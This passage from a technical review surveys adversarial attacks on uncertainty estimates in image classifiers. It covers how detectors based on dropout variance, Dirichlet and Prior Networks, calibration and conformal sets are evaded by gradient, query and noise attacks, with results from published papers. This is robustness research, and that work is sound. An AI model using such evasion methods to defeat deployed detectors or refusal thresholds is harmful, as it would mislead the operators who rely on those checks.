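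Ledda and colleagues describe the same two stages for attacks that push the average prediction towards a wrong class. An attacker who does not need a wrong class can avoid the first stage. The first stage can also help an attacker find the decision boundary. Tuna and colleagues used gradients to increase dropout variance as well as the loss, which raised the misclassification rate from 82.59% to 85.40% on MNIST and from 88.06% to 90.03% on CIFAR-10.

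### Dropout variance as a detector

Feinman and colleagues proposed their detector in March 2017. They reasoned that an attacked image lies outside the region that natural images occupy, so the model has seen little data near it and its random passes should disagree. They computed the variance over 50 dropout passes and a density score, which measures how close the image's features are to those of training images of the predicted class. A logistic regression on the two scores separated attacked images from a mixture of clean images and images with random noise similar in size to the attack. Over all the attacks they tried, the AUROC was 92.59% on MNIST, 85.54% on CIFAR-10 and 90.20% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

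The combined detector reached 95.41% on CIFAR-10 against the version of BIM that continues past the decision boundary. The variance had dropped below that of the original image in nearly every case, so a rule that rejects only high-variance inputs would have done badly. The density score fell in 98.8% of cases and was probably responsible for the detector's success.

Two months later, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested this detector and nine others in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They implemented the variance score on its own, as the sum of the variances of all the output probabilities, with a threshold of 0.02. With two classes, the score reaches 0.02 if half the passes give a class a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.7. On MNIST, the detector caught 96% of attacks by FGSM and JSMA, a method that changes a few pixels at a time, with a false-alarm rate under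 1%. (Ledda and colleagues misattribute the 96% to CIFAR-10.) Against C&W attacks on the undefended network, it still caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner then attacked the classifier and the detector together. Their first attempt added the variance to the attack's objective as if "attacked" were an extra class, but the detector still caught 60% of the attacked inputs. The variance depends on softmax probabilities, which change over several orders of magnitude, while the rest of the objective uses logits, so no single weighting of the two worked. Their second attempt left out the variance and used a set of fixed networks, each with a different random part switched off. They looked for one change to the input that made all of these networks predict the target class. If enough of them do, new dropout passes will almost always predict that class too, so the variance is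 low.

This attack fooled the detector 98% of the time. In terms of the linear example, it went further past the boundary, which required larger changes. On MNIST, the average L2 length of the changes rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which a person may begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes were still invisible. The attack also carried over to a network that the attacker could not see and that was trained on different data. It fooled that network with 90% of the MNIST examples, and with 98% when the average length was 4.23.

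Carlini and Wagner considered the uncertainty detector the only one of the ten that was not completely broken, because it made attacks measurably harder. The density score did worse. On CIFAR-10, the attacked image scored as more typical than the original 80% of the time, and on MNIST an adapted attack beat the detector with an average perturbation length of 3.81.

### Mutual information as a detector

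Smith and Gal suggested in 2018 that the choice of score was part of the problem. Entropy is also high for ambiguous but harmless images, so they expected mutual information to do better. They tested this on photographs of cats and dogs with a ResNet, a common type of image network. They retrained only its last layers and used dropout only there. They then tried to distinguish attacked images from clean and noisy ones using 20 passes through the network.

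| Attack (ε = 5) | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| BIM | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| MIM | 0.05 | 0.66 |

An AUROC of 0.07 means that the attacked image had lower entropy in 93% of random pairs of one attacked and one ordinary image. The iterative attacks had pushed images well past the decision boundary, and the network was more confident about them than about ordinary images. Mutual information seemed to retain some signal, but its AUROC of 0.73 is too low for a useful detector. Smith and Gal did not present dropout as a convincing defence. They also searched for gaps in the uncertainty of an MNIST network and found meaningless images that it classified confidently, such as a scribble classified as a 2. Combining several dropout networks removed some of these gaps.

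Feng and colleagues found three errors in the code behind the mutual information result: the network's normalisation layers used statistics from the test batch, the program cropped the noisy images incorrectly, and it applied softmax twice. Together, these errors made the model accept the noisy images and reject the clean and attacked ones, which inflated the ROC curves. With the errors fixed, neither entropy nor mutual information detected attacks better than chance.

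Feng and colleagues also ran their own tests on four kinds of Bayesian network, with half the images clean and half attacked. They refused a growing share of the images, starting with the most uncertain, and averaged the accuracy on the rest. If the network misclassifies every attacked image and classifies every clean one correctly, this average is 87.5% for a perfect detector, 50% for a random one and 12.5% for one that refuses all the clean images first.

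For Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the figure was 77.0% under FGSM and 22.9% under PGD with 40 iterations. Part of the gap arose because the network still classified 26% of the FGSM images correctly, compared with 4% under PGD. PGD also brought the uncertainty below the level of clean images, which FGSM did not, even though PGD's objective contained only the class. A second phase of 40 iterations, which targeted the uncertainty, lowered the figure only slightly more, to 19.7%.

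A small MNIST network that used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most exact method of sampling the weights, scored 63.2% under PGD, which is better than random and so not the complete failure that Feng and colleagues describe. On FashionMNIST the same method scored 47.7%. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is too slow for large networks, so it has little practical value as a defence.

### Gaussian processes and Prior Networks

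A Gaussian process classifier has a smoother uncertainty score than a neural network. In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) found that even untuned uncertainty thresholds rejected adversarial examples in many scenarios. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) showed how to evade them with the High-Confidence Low-Uncertainty attack, which looks for the smallest L2 change that causes a confident error without raising the uncertainty.

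In the linear example, with entropy as the uncertainty, confidence in the wrong class passes the required 95% at distance 1.74, and the entropy returns to its original level at distance 2. Grosse and Smith's group solved the problem for small two-class tasks, such as telling a 3 from an 8 or spam from ordinary email. Every attack succeeded against the Gaussian process, although the confidence was often about 94.8%, just short of the target. Keeping the uncertainty down barely increased the size of the change. For 3 against 8, the average size per feature was 0.029 without this condition and 0.030 with it.

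Bayesian neural networks given the same examples misclassified many of them with high confidence and low uncertainty. By contrast, the errors caused by C&W examples made on an ordinary network mostly came with high uncertainty. The tasks were small, with only 750 training samples for the Gaussian process, but the transfer shows that two quite different Bayesian models can be confidently wrong about the same inputs.

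Malinin and Gales trained two of their Prior Networks, Dirichlet models that also learn from OOD examples. Both were trained on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as OOD data, and the second also had FGSM images as OOD data. They counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image and did not refuse it, and called the share of such attacks the joint success rate. They set the refusal threshold where this rate equalled the share of clean images refused.

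Attacks that took no account of the detector gave these results:

- For an ordinary network and for Monte Carlo dropout, BIM and MIM had joint success rates above 90% even with small changes.
- For the standard Prior Network, the rate peaked at 80%, with an ε of 30 (presumably out of 255 pixel levels).
- For the Prior Network trained on FGSM images, it peaked at 15%.

Because of how the threshold is set, a joint success rate of 15% means that the system also refuses 15% of clean images. A system that refused only 5% of them would accept at least as many attacks. At a joint success rate of 90%, the system refuses nearly all clean images, because the model is less uncertain about the attacked ones. Malinin and Gales suggest refusing images with unusually low uncertainty scores as well as those with unusually high ones.

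An attacker can get around that rule by keeping the score unchanged. Malinin and Gales tried this by swapping the model's original outputs for the two most likely classes and using the result as the target. This changes the prediction but not the entropy, as at distance 2 in the linear example. With MIM and an ε of 40, the attack worked almost every time on the ordinary network. On the Prior Networks, it reached the target class only 45% of the time, or 40% with the FGSM training, and the detector's AUROC fell by about 10 percentage points.

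Malinin and Gales took this as evidence that properly trained uncertainty makes attacks hard, but called for tests with stronger attacks. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the standard Prior Network, which was not trained on attacked images, resisted a very large budget almost as well as the one that was. The attack's objective may have been hard to optimise. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt failed to evade the detector 60% of the time for this reason, and a better objective raised the success rate to 98%.

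### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still build detectors on uncertainty, but usually combine it with other signals. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) alters each image several times, for example by flipping or blurring it, and measures how much the classifier's output changes. An evidential network then uses these measurements to classify the image as clean or as one of five types of attack, including FGSM and PGD. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, the AUROC is 92.1% for types of attack that the system has learned to recognise. Boughdiri and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can change the class while keeping confidence high, and list new adaptive attacks among the remaining risks.

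Bayesian networks have been no less vulnerable to attacks that directly target the uncertainty score. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), an attack with ε = 0.5 nearly erased the difference in entropy between MNIST digits and out-of-distribution images from notMNIST.

Judging many inputs together gives better results. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of images with a set of known clean ones and raises an alarm if the two differ too much, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. One statistic measures how widely the network's features spread across the batch. Another measures how much each image's features vary under random noise. On CIFAR-10, the spread statistic alone detected every batch attacked with PGD at 4/255, with only 10 images per batch.

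When Zhou and colleagues changed PGD to keep that statistic low as well, detection fell from 100% to 18.6%. The noise statistic had a lower detection rate at first but was harder to suppress, and its rate fell from 48.6% to 38.8%. Combined, the two statistics still detected 81.8% of batches against an attack that targeted both, and 99.8% with batches of 20. This is an advance over an older batch test, which Carlini and Wagner found in 2017 to be useless against C&W attacks even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

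However, a batch alarm does not identify which images are attacked, and harmless changes in the incoming data can set it off. An attacker can also avoid detection by mixing attacked images with clean ones. When 40 of the 50 images in a batch were clean, the combined test raised an alarm for only 35% of batches, even though the attack was not designed to evade the test.

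## Gradient attacks on the uncertainty score itself

PGD can lower or raise any quantity that has a gradient with respect to the input. In a misclassification attack this quantity is the classification loss, and the uncertainty falls only once the input is well past the decision boundary. An attacker who just wants the system to accept an input can put the uncertainty score U in place of the loss:

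δ ← δ − α sign(∇U(x + δ))

An overconfidence attack subtracts the gradient step to lower the uncertainty score, while an underconfidence attack adds it to raise the score. Both use the same projection. The program keeps the input with the lowest uncertainty it has found, or the highest for an underconfidence attack. The attacker does not need the true label.

### How the score shapes the attack

For a softmax network, the derivative of the entropy H with respect to the logit of class k is

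∂H/∂z_k = −p_k (ln p_k + H)

A step that lowers H therefore favours classes whose probability is above e^(−H) over the rest. For the outputs (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), H is 0.83 and the cut-off is 0.44, so only the leading class gains. For (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), the cut-off is 0.39, so both leading classes gain and the attack can get stuck near a tie, with an entropy of about 0.69. If all classes are equally likely, which is the ideal output for an OOD input, the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction.

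Choosing one class c and minimising −ln p_c avoids both problems, because the derivative of −ln p_c with respect to z_c is p_c − 1, which is zero only when p_c = 1. Maximising the confidence p_c gives the same direction, since its gradient is p_c times that of ln p_c. On a single softmax network, several published overconfidence attacks use this direction, including the attack on OOD images by Zeng and colleagues. These attacks differ mainly in which inputs they change and how many steps they take.

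Unlike entropy, variance can fall to zero without the prediction becoming confident. Suppose two dropout passes output (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). An attack that moves both to (0.5, 0.5) reduces the variance to zero but leaves the entropy at 0.69, so a system that checks only variance would accept the input even though the prediction favors neither class. An attack that moves both passes to (0.99, 0.01) lowers both scores. In general, a confident average prediction limits how much the passes can disagree, because the variance summed over the classes cannot exceed 1 − p̄_c², where p̄_c is the average probability of the leading class. An average confidence of 99% thus keeps the summed variance below 0.02, the threshold in Carlini and Wagner's tests.

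Total evidence has a similar one-way link to entropy. In evidential deep learning, an attack that lowers the uncertainty K/S can leave several classes tied, each with plenty of evidence. But a prediction can't be highly confident with little total evidence, because every α_k is at least 1, which caps confidence at 1 − (K − 1)/S. With ten classes, 95% confidence requires S to be at least 180, so K/S is at most 0.056. Prior Networks can be confident with little total evidence because they use α_k = exp(z_k), which can be close to zero.

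### Minimum variance, auto-target and stabilising attacks

In their 2023 paper, Ledda and colleagues compared three objectives for models that average several predictions:

- The minimum variance attack (MVA) minimises the logarithm of the variance across the predictions, summed over the classes.
- The auto-target attack (ATA) minimises −ln p̄_c, where c is the most likely wrong class. It adapts Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout networks.
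- The stabilising attack (STAB) also minimises −ln p̄_c, but c is the most likely class, right or wrong.

Ledda and colleagues attacked ResNets of three sizes trained on CIFAR-10. Some used Monte Carlo dropout with rates of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, some had dropout added only after training, and others formed deep ensembles of five. The attacks used PGD with L∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and 150 steps of size 0.002. They averaged 30 passes at each step of the attack, then measured variance and entropy with 100 fresh passes.

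On dropout networks, STAB lowered both scores more than the other two attacks did. MVA was less effective against entropy, as the coin-toss example suggests. Neither attack reduced accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images.

The comparison with misclassification attacks depends on which input the program saves. One version of ATA saved an attacked input only if the model misclassified it. The uncertainty then rose at small budgets and fell at larger ones, as it does under ordinary PGD. Another version saved whichever input had the lowest uncertainty, and the uncertainty fell steadily. ATA was still less efficient than STAB at small budgets, because it pulls a correctly classified input back across the boundary. By 8/255 the two were often close, but ATA remained less efficient on networks with dropout added after training.

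To test attacks on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 CIFAR-100 images and perturbed only the CIFAR-100 images. An ideal model would refuse all the CIFAR-100 images first. Every method did reasonably well without an attack, but as the perturbation budget grew, they began to refuse CIFAR-10 images before CIFAR-100 ones. At a budget of 8/255, the STAB attack broke the deep ensemble and both kinds of dropout network.

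Ledda and colleagues were surprised to find deep ensembles the least robust. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the attacks cut the ensemble's variance to around 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁴ for networks trained with dropout. One likely reason is that the attacker optimises against the same five networks that later compute the score, whereas each new dropout pass switches off a different random part of the network. The difference may matter little in practice, since a threshold near Carlini and Wagner's 0.02 would accept the attacked inputs in both cases.

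For distance-based models such as DUQ, the attack moves the input's features towards the nearest class centre, with no averaging needed. The paper's formula minimises a kernel that is largest at zero distance, so an implementation has to maximise it instead. Small changes quickly spoiled DUQ's ability to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, but larger budgets did not bring its accuracy on the mixture to zero. Ledda and colleagues suggest that OOD features may be hard to bring close to a centre. But they ran this attack for only 10 steps of 0.001, which can move a pixel by at most 0.01, or 2.6/255. Unless the steps were on a different scale from the budget, the attack could not use most of its 8/255 budget, and DUQ's apparent resistance may only reflect a short attack.

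They also attacked a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel of a photograph, on the PASCAL VOC dataset with a budget of 2/255. MVA lowered the variance overall but not along the edges of objects, where the predicted class has to change abruptly. Pushing every pixel towards the most common class, usually the background, removed the edges and the uncertainty along them.

### Reversing the order of confidence

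An attack that lowers every uncertainty score equally leaves the ranking of inputs intact, so an operator could in principle correct for it by setting a new threshold. ACE, the attack by Galil and El-Yaniv, disrupts the ranking by raising the confidence of wrong predictions and lowering that of correct ones. The white-box version uses the target network's gradient, while the black-box version uses a substitute network's. Both take a single signed gradient step and, if it changes the predicted class, halve it up to 15 times.

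Galil and El-Yaniv attacked networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using its 50,000 validation images. Their substitute was an ensemble of ten ResNet50 networks. The table gives the AURC (the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all levels of coverage) multiplied by 1,000. The last row is the AURC if every error were ranked as more confident than every correct prediction, which is r + r ln(1/r) for an error rate r.

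| Attack | ε | ResNet50 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Substitute | 0.0005 | 141.9 | 78.8 |
| Substitute | 0.005 | 436.9 | 185.1 |
| Substitute | 0.05 | 456.6 | 300.9 |
| White-box | 0.0005 | 269.0 | 291.5 |
| White-box | 0.005 | 555.4 | 553.3 |
| Worst possible ranking | | 582 | 558 |

With ε = 0.005 (1.3/255), the white-box attack almost perfectly reversed EfficientNetB0's confidence ranking. Nearly all of its 20% most confident predictions were wrong, although its accuracy was still 77.67%. The substitute attack did much more damage to ResNet50, which has the same architecture as the substitutes. The step at ε = 0.0005 is about an eighth of one level in an ordinary image file, so results at that ε apply only to an attacker who can feed numbers directly to the network.

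Deep ensembles held up better here than in Ledda and colleagues' tests. With substitute models of the same architecture and ε = 0.005, the AURC of an ensemble of five ResNet50s rose from 63.8 to 279.1, compared with 436.9 for a single ResNet50, and larger ensembles were more resilient. But the white-box attack with the same ε still made the AURC of ensembles about eight times worse, roughly the same factor as for a single network. The two papers measure different things, so an ensemble can do badly in one test and comparatively well in the other. Ledda and colleagues measured how far 150 steps can lower a variance, while the AURC results show how much one step can disrupt a ranking.

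### Calibration attacks

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) also keep the predicted class fixed but aim to make a model's confidence diverge from its accuracy. Their underconfidence attack minimises the gap between the top two class probabilities, and their overconfidence attack maximises the top probability. A maximum miscalibration attack applies the underconfidence attack to correct predictions and the overconfidence attack to wrong ones, like ACE but with many steps. A random confidence attack picks a target confidence at random for each input.

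The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the damage to calibration. It groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size. If a model with K classes and accuracy q gave all its wrong predictions a confidence of 1 and all its correct ones the minimum of 1/K, its ECE would be (1 − q) + q(1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K.

The attacks can use PGD, but the main results come from Square Attack, a gradient-free search that changes random squares of the image. The figures are for two networks trained on CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy and a vision transformer (ViT) with 93.5%.

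| Attack | ECE, ResNet | Mean confidence, ResNet | ECE, ViT | Mean confidence, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.916 | 0.064 | 0.882 |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.465 | 0.572 | 0.404 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.996 | 0.043 | 0.974 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.502 | 0.616 | 0.431 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.514 | 0.549 | 0.471 |

The highest possible ECE for both networks is about 0.99, and Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a limited number of iterations. The objective is probably at least as important. It only brings the top two class probabilities together, and the program stops when they are within 0.01 of each other. That can happen at a confidence just under 0.5, far above the minimum of 0.01 for 100 classes.

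Under the overconfidence attack, mean confidence is 0.996, so nearly every prediction passes any ordinary acceptance threshold, including nearly all of the 12% that are wrong. The attack still appears mild, and it even improved the ViT's ECE, because that network had been underconfident.

Obadinma and colleagues also found that raising the confidence takes more queries than lowering it. For ResNet inputs with confidence near 90%, a 10-point decrease took 8.5 queries on average and a 10-point increase took 36.5. From 80%, the averages were 6.5 and 9.8. Part of this asymmetry comes from the probability scale. With two classes, going from 90% to 80% changes the difference in logits by 0.8, while going from 90% to 99% changes it by 2.4. The asymmetry was much larger for the ViT, where a decrease from 90% took 20 queries and an increase took 884, and the scale alone does not explain this.

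Detectors built for misclassification attacks do worse against attacks on the uncertainty score. On CIFAR-100, three such detectors had AUROCs of 94% to 100% against ordinary PGD, 65% to 83% against the PGD underconfidence attack, and 89% to 97% against the PGD overconfidence attack. Their AUROCs were 52% to 78% against the Square Attack version of the overconfidence attack, but this may be partly because there was little to detect. The median ResNet image needed one query, presumably because the network was already almost certain about it.

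An attack designed to keep one network's predicted class fixed can also change the class on another. When Obadinma and colleagues applied a PGD underconfidence attack on the ViT to an average of the ViT and the ResNet, mean confidence fell from 0.920 to 0.637, but the ECE only rose from 0.028 to 0.048. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE, so accuracy must have fallen to 69% or lower. The attack therefore acted on the average as an ordinary misclassification attack that left predictions with low confidence.

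### Dirichlet models under attack

Dirichlet models should be harder to fool in this way, since they output an amount of evidence as well as class probabilities. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested four of them:

- **EvNet** is the evidential model of Sensoy and colleagues.
- **PriorNet** is the Prior Network of Malinin and Gales.
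- **PostNet** derives its evidence from an estimate of how densely the training data fill the region around the input's features.
- **DDNet** is a single network trained to reproduce the range of predictions of an ensemble.

Kopetzki and colleagues published the work at the machine learning conference ICML, but the figures below come from their October 2020 preprint. They used MNIST with KMNIST as OOD data, CIFAR-10 with SVHN as OOD data, and two tabular datasets with some classes held out as OOD. Segment describes patches of outdoor images, and Sensorless Drive contains current readings from electric motors.

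Label attacks used FGSM or PGD to raise the cross-entropy. Uncertainty attacks used the same methods to raise or lower the differential entropy, the mutual information or the total S, which the paper calls precision. The budgets ranged from 0.1 to 4.0. In the main tables they must be measured in L2, because the models still classified about 90% of MNIST digits correctly at 1.0, and an L∞ budget of 1.0 would let an attacker turn any digit into any other.

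To flag errors, the score should be higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones. The next table shows results on CIFAR-10 without an attack and under PGD label attacks of length 0.5. The AUPR measures how well a high S picks out correct predictions.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | AUPR, clean | AUPR, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 89.5% | 13.2% | 98.7% | 7.8% |
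| PriorNet | 88.2% | 54.0% | 92.9% | 37.6% |
| DDNet | 86.1% | 20.5% | 97.6% | 18.1% |
| EvNet | 89.8% | 11.5% | 97.9% | 10.2% |

Much of the collapse in AUPR follows from the fall in accuracy, because a random score would have an AUPR equal to the accuracy. But all four AUPR values under attack are below the accuracy, so the models tended to assign more evidence to their errors than to their correct predictions.

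The models' scores could not reliably separate images under a PGD label attack from clean ones. On CIFAR-10 with differential entropy, the AUPR was between 48% and 63% at an attack length of 0.1 and between 31% and 43% at 4.0. With equal numbers of attacked and clean images, chance is 50% and the minimum is 1 − ln 2, or 30.7%, which occurs when every attacked image has lower uncertainty than every clean one. PostNet and DDNet came close to that minimum. On MNIST, uncertainty rose before it fell. DDNet's AUPR was 53% at 0.1, 96% at 2.0 and 86% at 4.0, so a test that stopped at 2.0 would have made it look like a good detector. FGSM attacks were generally easier to detect.

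**Separating ID from OOD.** In this test, Kopetzki and colleagues attacked the uncertainty score itself, altering either OOD inputs to make them look in-distribution or ID inputs to make them look OOD. The figures below are AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, before and after an attack of length 0.5 on the SVHN images. In each column, the attack appears to target the same score that is used to compute the AUROC.

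| Model | Differential entropy | Precision (S) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 87.0 → 33.5 | 87.4 → 30.1 | 82.9 → 8.9 |
| PriorNet | 62.4 → 14.8 | 45.6 → 5.4 | 48.0 → 6.7 |
| DDNet | 87.0 → 26.2 | 84.9 → 34.6 | 85.9 → 32.1 |
| EvNet | 88.0 → 47.9 | 61.2 → 16.8 | 63.3 → 17.7 |

Every result under attack was below chance. The most vulnerable score varied by model. Mutual information was by far the weakest for PostNet, and both precision and mutual information were weaker than differential entropy for EvNet and PriorNet, but for DDNet differential entropy fell the most. Attacks on the ID images were about as damaging. With differential entropy and a length of 0.5, they lowered the AUROC to between 14% and 30%.

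The models trained on MNIST were more robust. After an attack of length 1.0 on the differential entropy of KMNIST images, the AUROC was still 97.7% for PriorNet and 95.8% for DDNet, but it fell to 62.6% for PostNet and 25.5% for EvNet. PGD can miss the worst case, as it did for PostNet on the motor data. PostNet's AUROC there fell from 85.3% to 27.3% at a length of 0.5, then rose to 99.5% at 4.0. An attack of length 4.0 allows every change that one of length 0.5 does, so the worst-case AUROC at 4.0 is at most 27.3%.

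The published version concludes that Dirichlet models are not robust on any of the three tasks. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) had reported that adaptive attacks on its improved Prior Networks took more computation than attacks on Monte Carlo dropout. The two results are compatible, because the improved Prior Networks had also undergone a form of adversarial training, and an attack that takes more computation can still succeed.

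### Whether moving one score moves the others

Combining several uncertainty scores might protect a system if an attack on one left the others intact. Galil and El-Yaniv ran a related test on Monte Carlo dropout. They attacked either the entropy over many passes, which the system used as its score, or the softmax confidence of one ordinary pass without dropout. Attacking the entropy was slightly more harmful at very small ε, but attacking the softmax confidence was much more harmful at larger ε.

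Galil and El-Yaniv found that attacking softmax confidence also works against SelectiveNet, which has a separate output trained to decide whether to refuse. On CIFAR-10, a SelectiveNet built on VGG16 made errors on 0.67% of the predictions it accepted at its usual coverage. With ε = 0.005, attacking the refusal output raised this to 7.72%, and attacking the softmax confidence raised it to 8.29%. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that softmax gives more direct control over the distance to the decision boundary. An attacker who does not know which score the system uses can therefore still cause many more errors among accepted predictions by attacking softmax confidence.

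Scores do not always fall together, though. The label attacks by Kopetzki and colleagues allow a comparison, since the same kind of attack underlies the results for every score. For PostNet on CIFAR-10 at a length of 4.0, the AUPR for detecting attacks was 31% with precision but 81% with mutual information. The attacked images had more total evidence than clean ones but also more mutual information, which can happen when the evidence is spread over several classes. (The preprint prints identical CIFAR-10 figures for precision and differential entropy in this test, so one set is probably a copying error.)

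An attacker who knows about both scores can include both in the objective. In the test above, PostNet's mutual information showed little resistance to a direct attack. A score may look robust only because nobody attacked it, so a tester should attack each score separately, then attack the complete acceptance rule, and record every score each time.

### Attacks on conformal prediction

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a set of classes instead of a number. In its simplest form, the set contains every class whose logit is at or above a threshold τ. The operator uses labelled calibration images to choose τ so that the set includes the true class at least some chosen share of the time, such as 90%. For that target and 2,000 calibration images, τ is the 1,801st highest logit of a true class. The guarantee holds only if new inputs are statistically similar to the calibration images,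 and an attack breaks that condition. The literature calls the share of sets that include the true class "coverage", but this report calls it the inclusion rate to distinguish it from the share of inputs that a system accepts.

*The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tested common conformal methods against ordinary 100-step PGD attacks at 8/255 and concluded that these methods need an adversarially trained network to give reasonable results under attack.

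Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed an attack to make the sets as large as possible. The size of a set is a whole number and has no useful gradient, so their Optimal Size Attack (OPSA) maximises a smooth substitute,

M = Σ_k σ((z_k − z_y)/T)

where y is the true class, T sets the sharpness, and σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^−v) goes from 0 to 1 as v increases. Each class counts for nearly 1 if its logit is well above that of the true class and nearly 0 if it is well below. Any set that includes the true class must also include every class above it, whatever the threshold, so the attacker does not need to know τ. But the attacker does need the true label. In effect, OPSA is a misclassification attack that tries to push the true class below all the others instead of just one.

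Bao and colleagues compared OPSA with other attacks on adversarially trained networks, using an L∞ budget of 8/255. For a network trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, the average prediction set contained 1.51 classes on clean images, 3.97 under PGD with 40 steps and 4.02 under OPSA with 10 steps. On CIFAR-100, the averages were 8.81, 32.04 and 32.30. OPSA therefore enlarged the sets only slightly more than PGD did. AutoAttack produced sets averaging only 2.66 classes on CIFAR-10, probably because it is designed to cause any misclassification, rather than to push the true class further down the ranking.

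The inclusion rate stayed near 90% throughout because Bao and colleagues attacked the calibration images as well as the test images. The threshold dropped along with the attacked logits, so the sets grew. If a system acts only on sets with a single class, larger sets mean more refusals, which makes OPSA an underconfidence attack in this experiment. An operator who calibrated on clean images would have a higher, fixed threshold. Lowering the true class's score could then remove it from the set, and if only one wrong class remained above the threshold, the system would act on it.

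## Attacks that use no gradients

An attacker who cannot compute gradients, even on a substitute network, can add random noise to an input or a pattern that image networks are sensitive to. If the system answers queries, the attacker can also try many variants of an input and keep the changes that help. Random noise is by far the weakest of these methods. Trying variants can be nearly as strong as a gradient attack, given enough queries.

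### Why random noise is weak

Gaussian noise adds an independent random value to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution. Uniform noise does the same with values drawn from a fixed interval. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white.

Take a linear score z = w·x + b with d input values, and a change of length ρ. If the change points along the gradient w, the score moves by ρ‖w‖₂. A random change is ρv, where v is a unit vector that is equally likely to point in any direction. Rotate the axes so that w lies along the first one. The score then moves by ρ‖w‖₂v₁, where v₁ is the first component of v. The squares of the d components add up to 1 and all have the same average, so that average is 1/d. The typical size of v₁ is therefore 1/√d, and the score typically moves by

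ρ‖w‖₂/√d

A step in a random direction typically changes the score √d times less than a step of the same length along the gradient, where d is the number of input values, and it is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. The factor √d is 28 for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a colour photograph of 224×224 pixels.

In the earlier linear example, the input had a margin of z = 4 and w had length 4. A change of 0.1 to each of 784 pixels has length 2.8. This change lowers z by 11.2 along the gradient and produces a very confident error, but it typically moves z by only 0.4 in a random direction, which changes the entropy from 0.09 to about 0.07 or 0.12. Random noise would need a length of about 28 to reach the boundary, enough to turn every black pixel white.

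The same reasoning applies to an uncertainty score, whether aleatoric or epistemic, because any smooth score is nearly linear over a short distance. If random noise beats a gradient attack of equal length, the gradient attack is probably faulty.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that when a network's decision boundary is nearly flat, the distance to it in a random direction is of the order of √d times the shortest distance, where d is the number of input dimensions. If an attacker picks m random directions and finds the best combination of them, the factor falls to √(d/m), which is 10 when m is 1% of d. On four image networks, with m between a quarter and a hundredth of d, the measured distances averaged at most 10% more than this formula predicts. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018)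 extended the analysis to other noise, including sparse noise that changes only some pixels.

### Noise that pushes every image the same way

The √d argument assumes that the noise averages to zero, which is often false in practice. Most of an MNIST image is black, and a black pixel cannot get darker. Clipping Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the valid range removes its negative half on the background. The background brightens by 0.04 on average, and the length of the change falls from 2.8 to about 2.0. The attack library Foolbox (Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020, *Foolbox Native*) includes noise attacks that account for clipping. Salt-and-pepper noise also brightens a black background, since only its white pixels show. This brightening is much the same in every draw, so its effect on the score does not cancel out.

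Noise can therefore shift the uncertainty of a whole dataset in one direction. Kopetzki and colleagues made many noisy copies of each image by adding Gaussian noise, then took the majority verdict on whether the image was in-distribution. They did this to certify robustness, but the results also show how noise affects verdicts based on a fixed threshold. The table gives the percentage of images with a correct and statistically reliable verdict, for noise with standard deviations (σ) of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The uncertainty score is differential entropy.

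| Model | CIFAR-10 judged ID (σ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.5) | SVHN judged OOD (σ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| PriorNet | 83.2, 97.8, 100 | 3.7, 0, 0 |
| PostNet | 23.6, 22.2, 0 | 99.3, 99.2, 100 |
| DDNet | 63.7, 88.7, 53.0 | 27.9, 8.7, 77.6 |
| EvNet | 53.2, 58.3, 13.1 | 54.9, 48.1, 94.3 |

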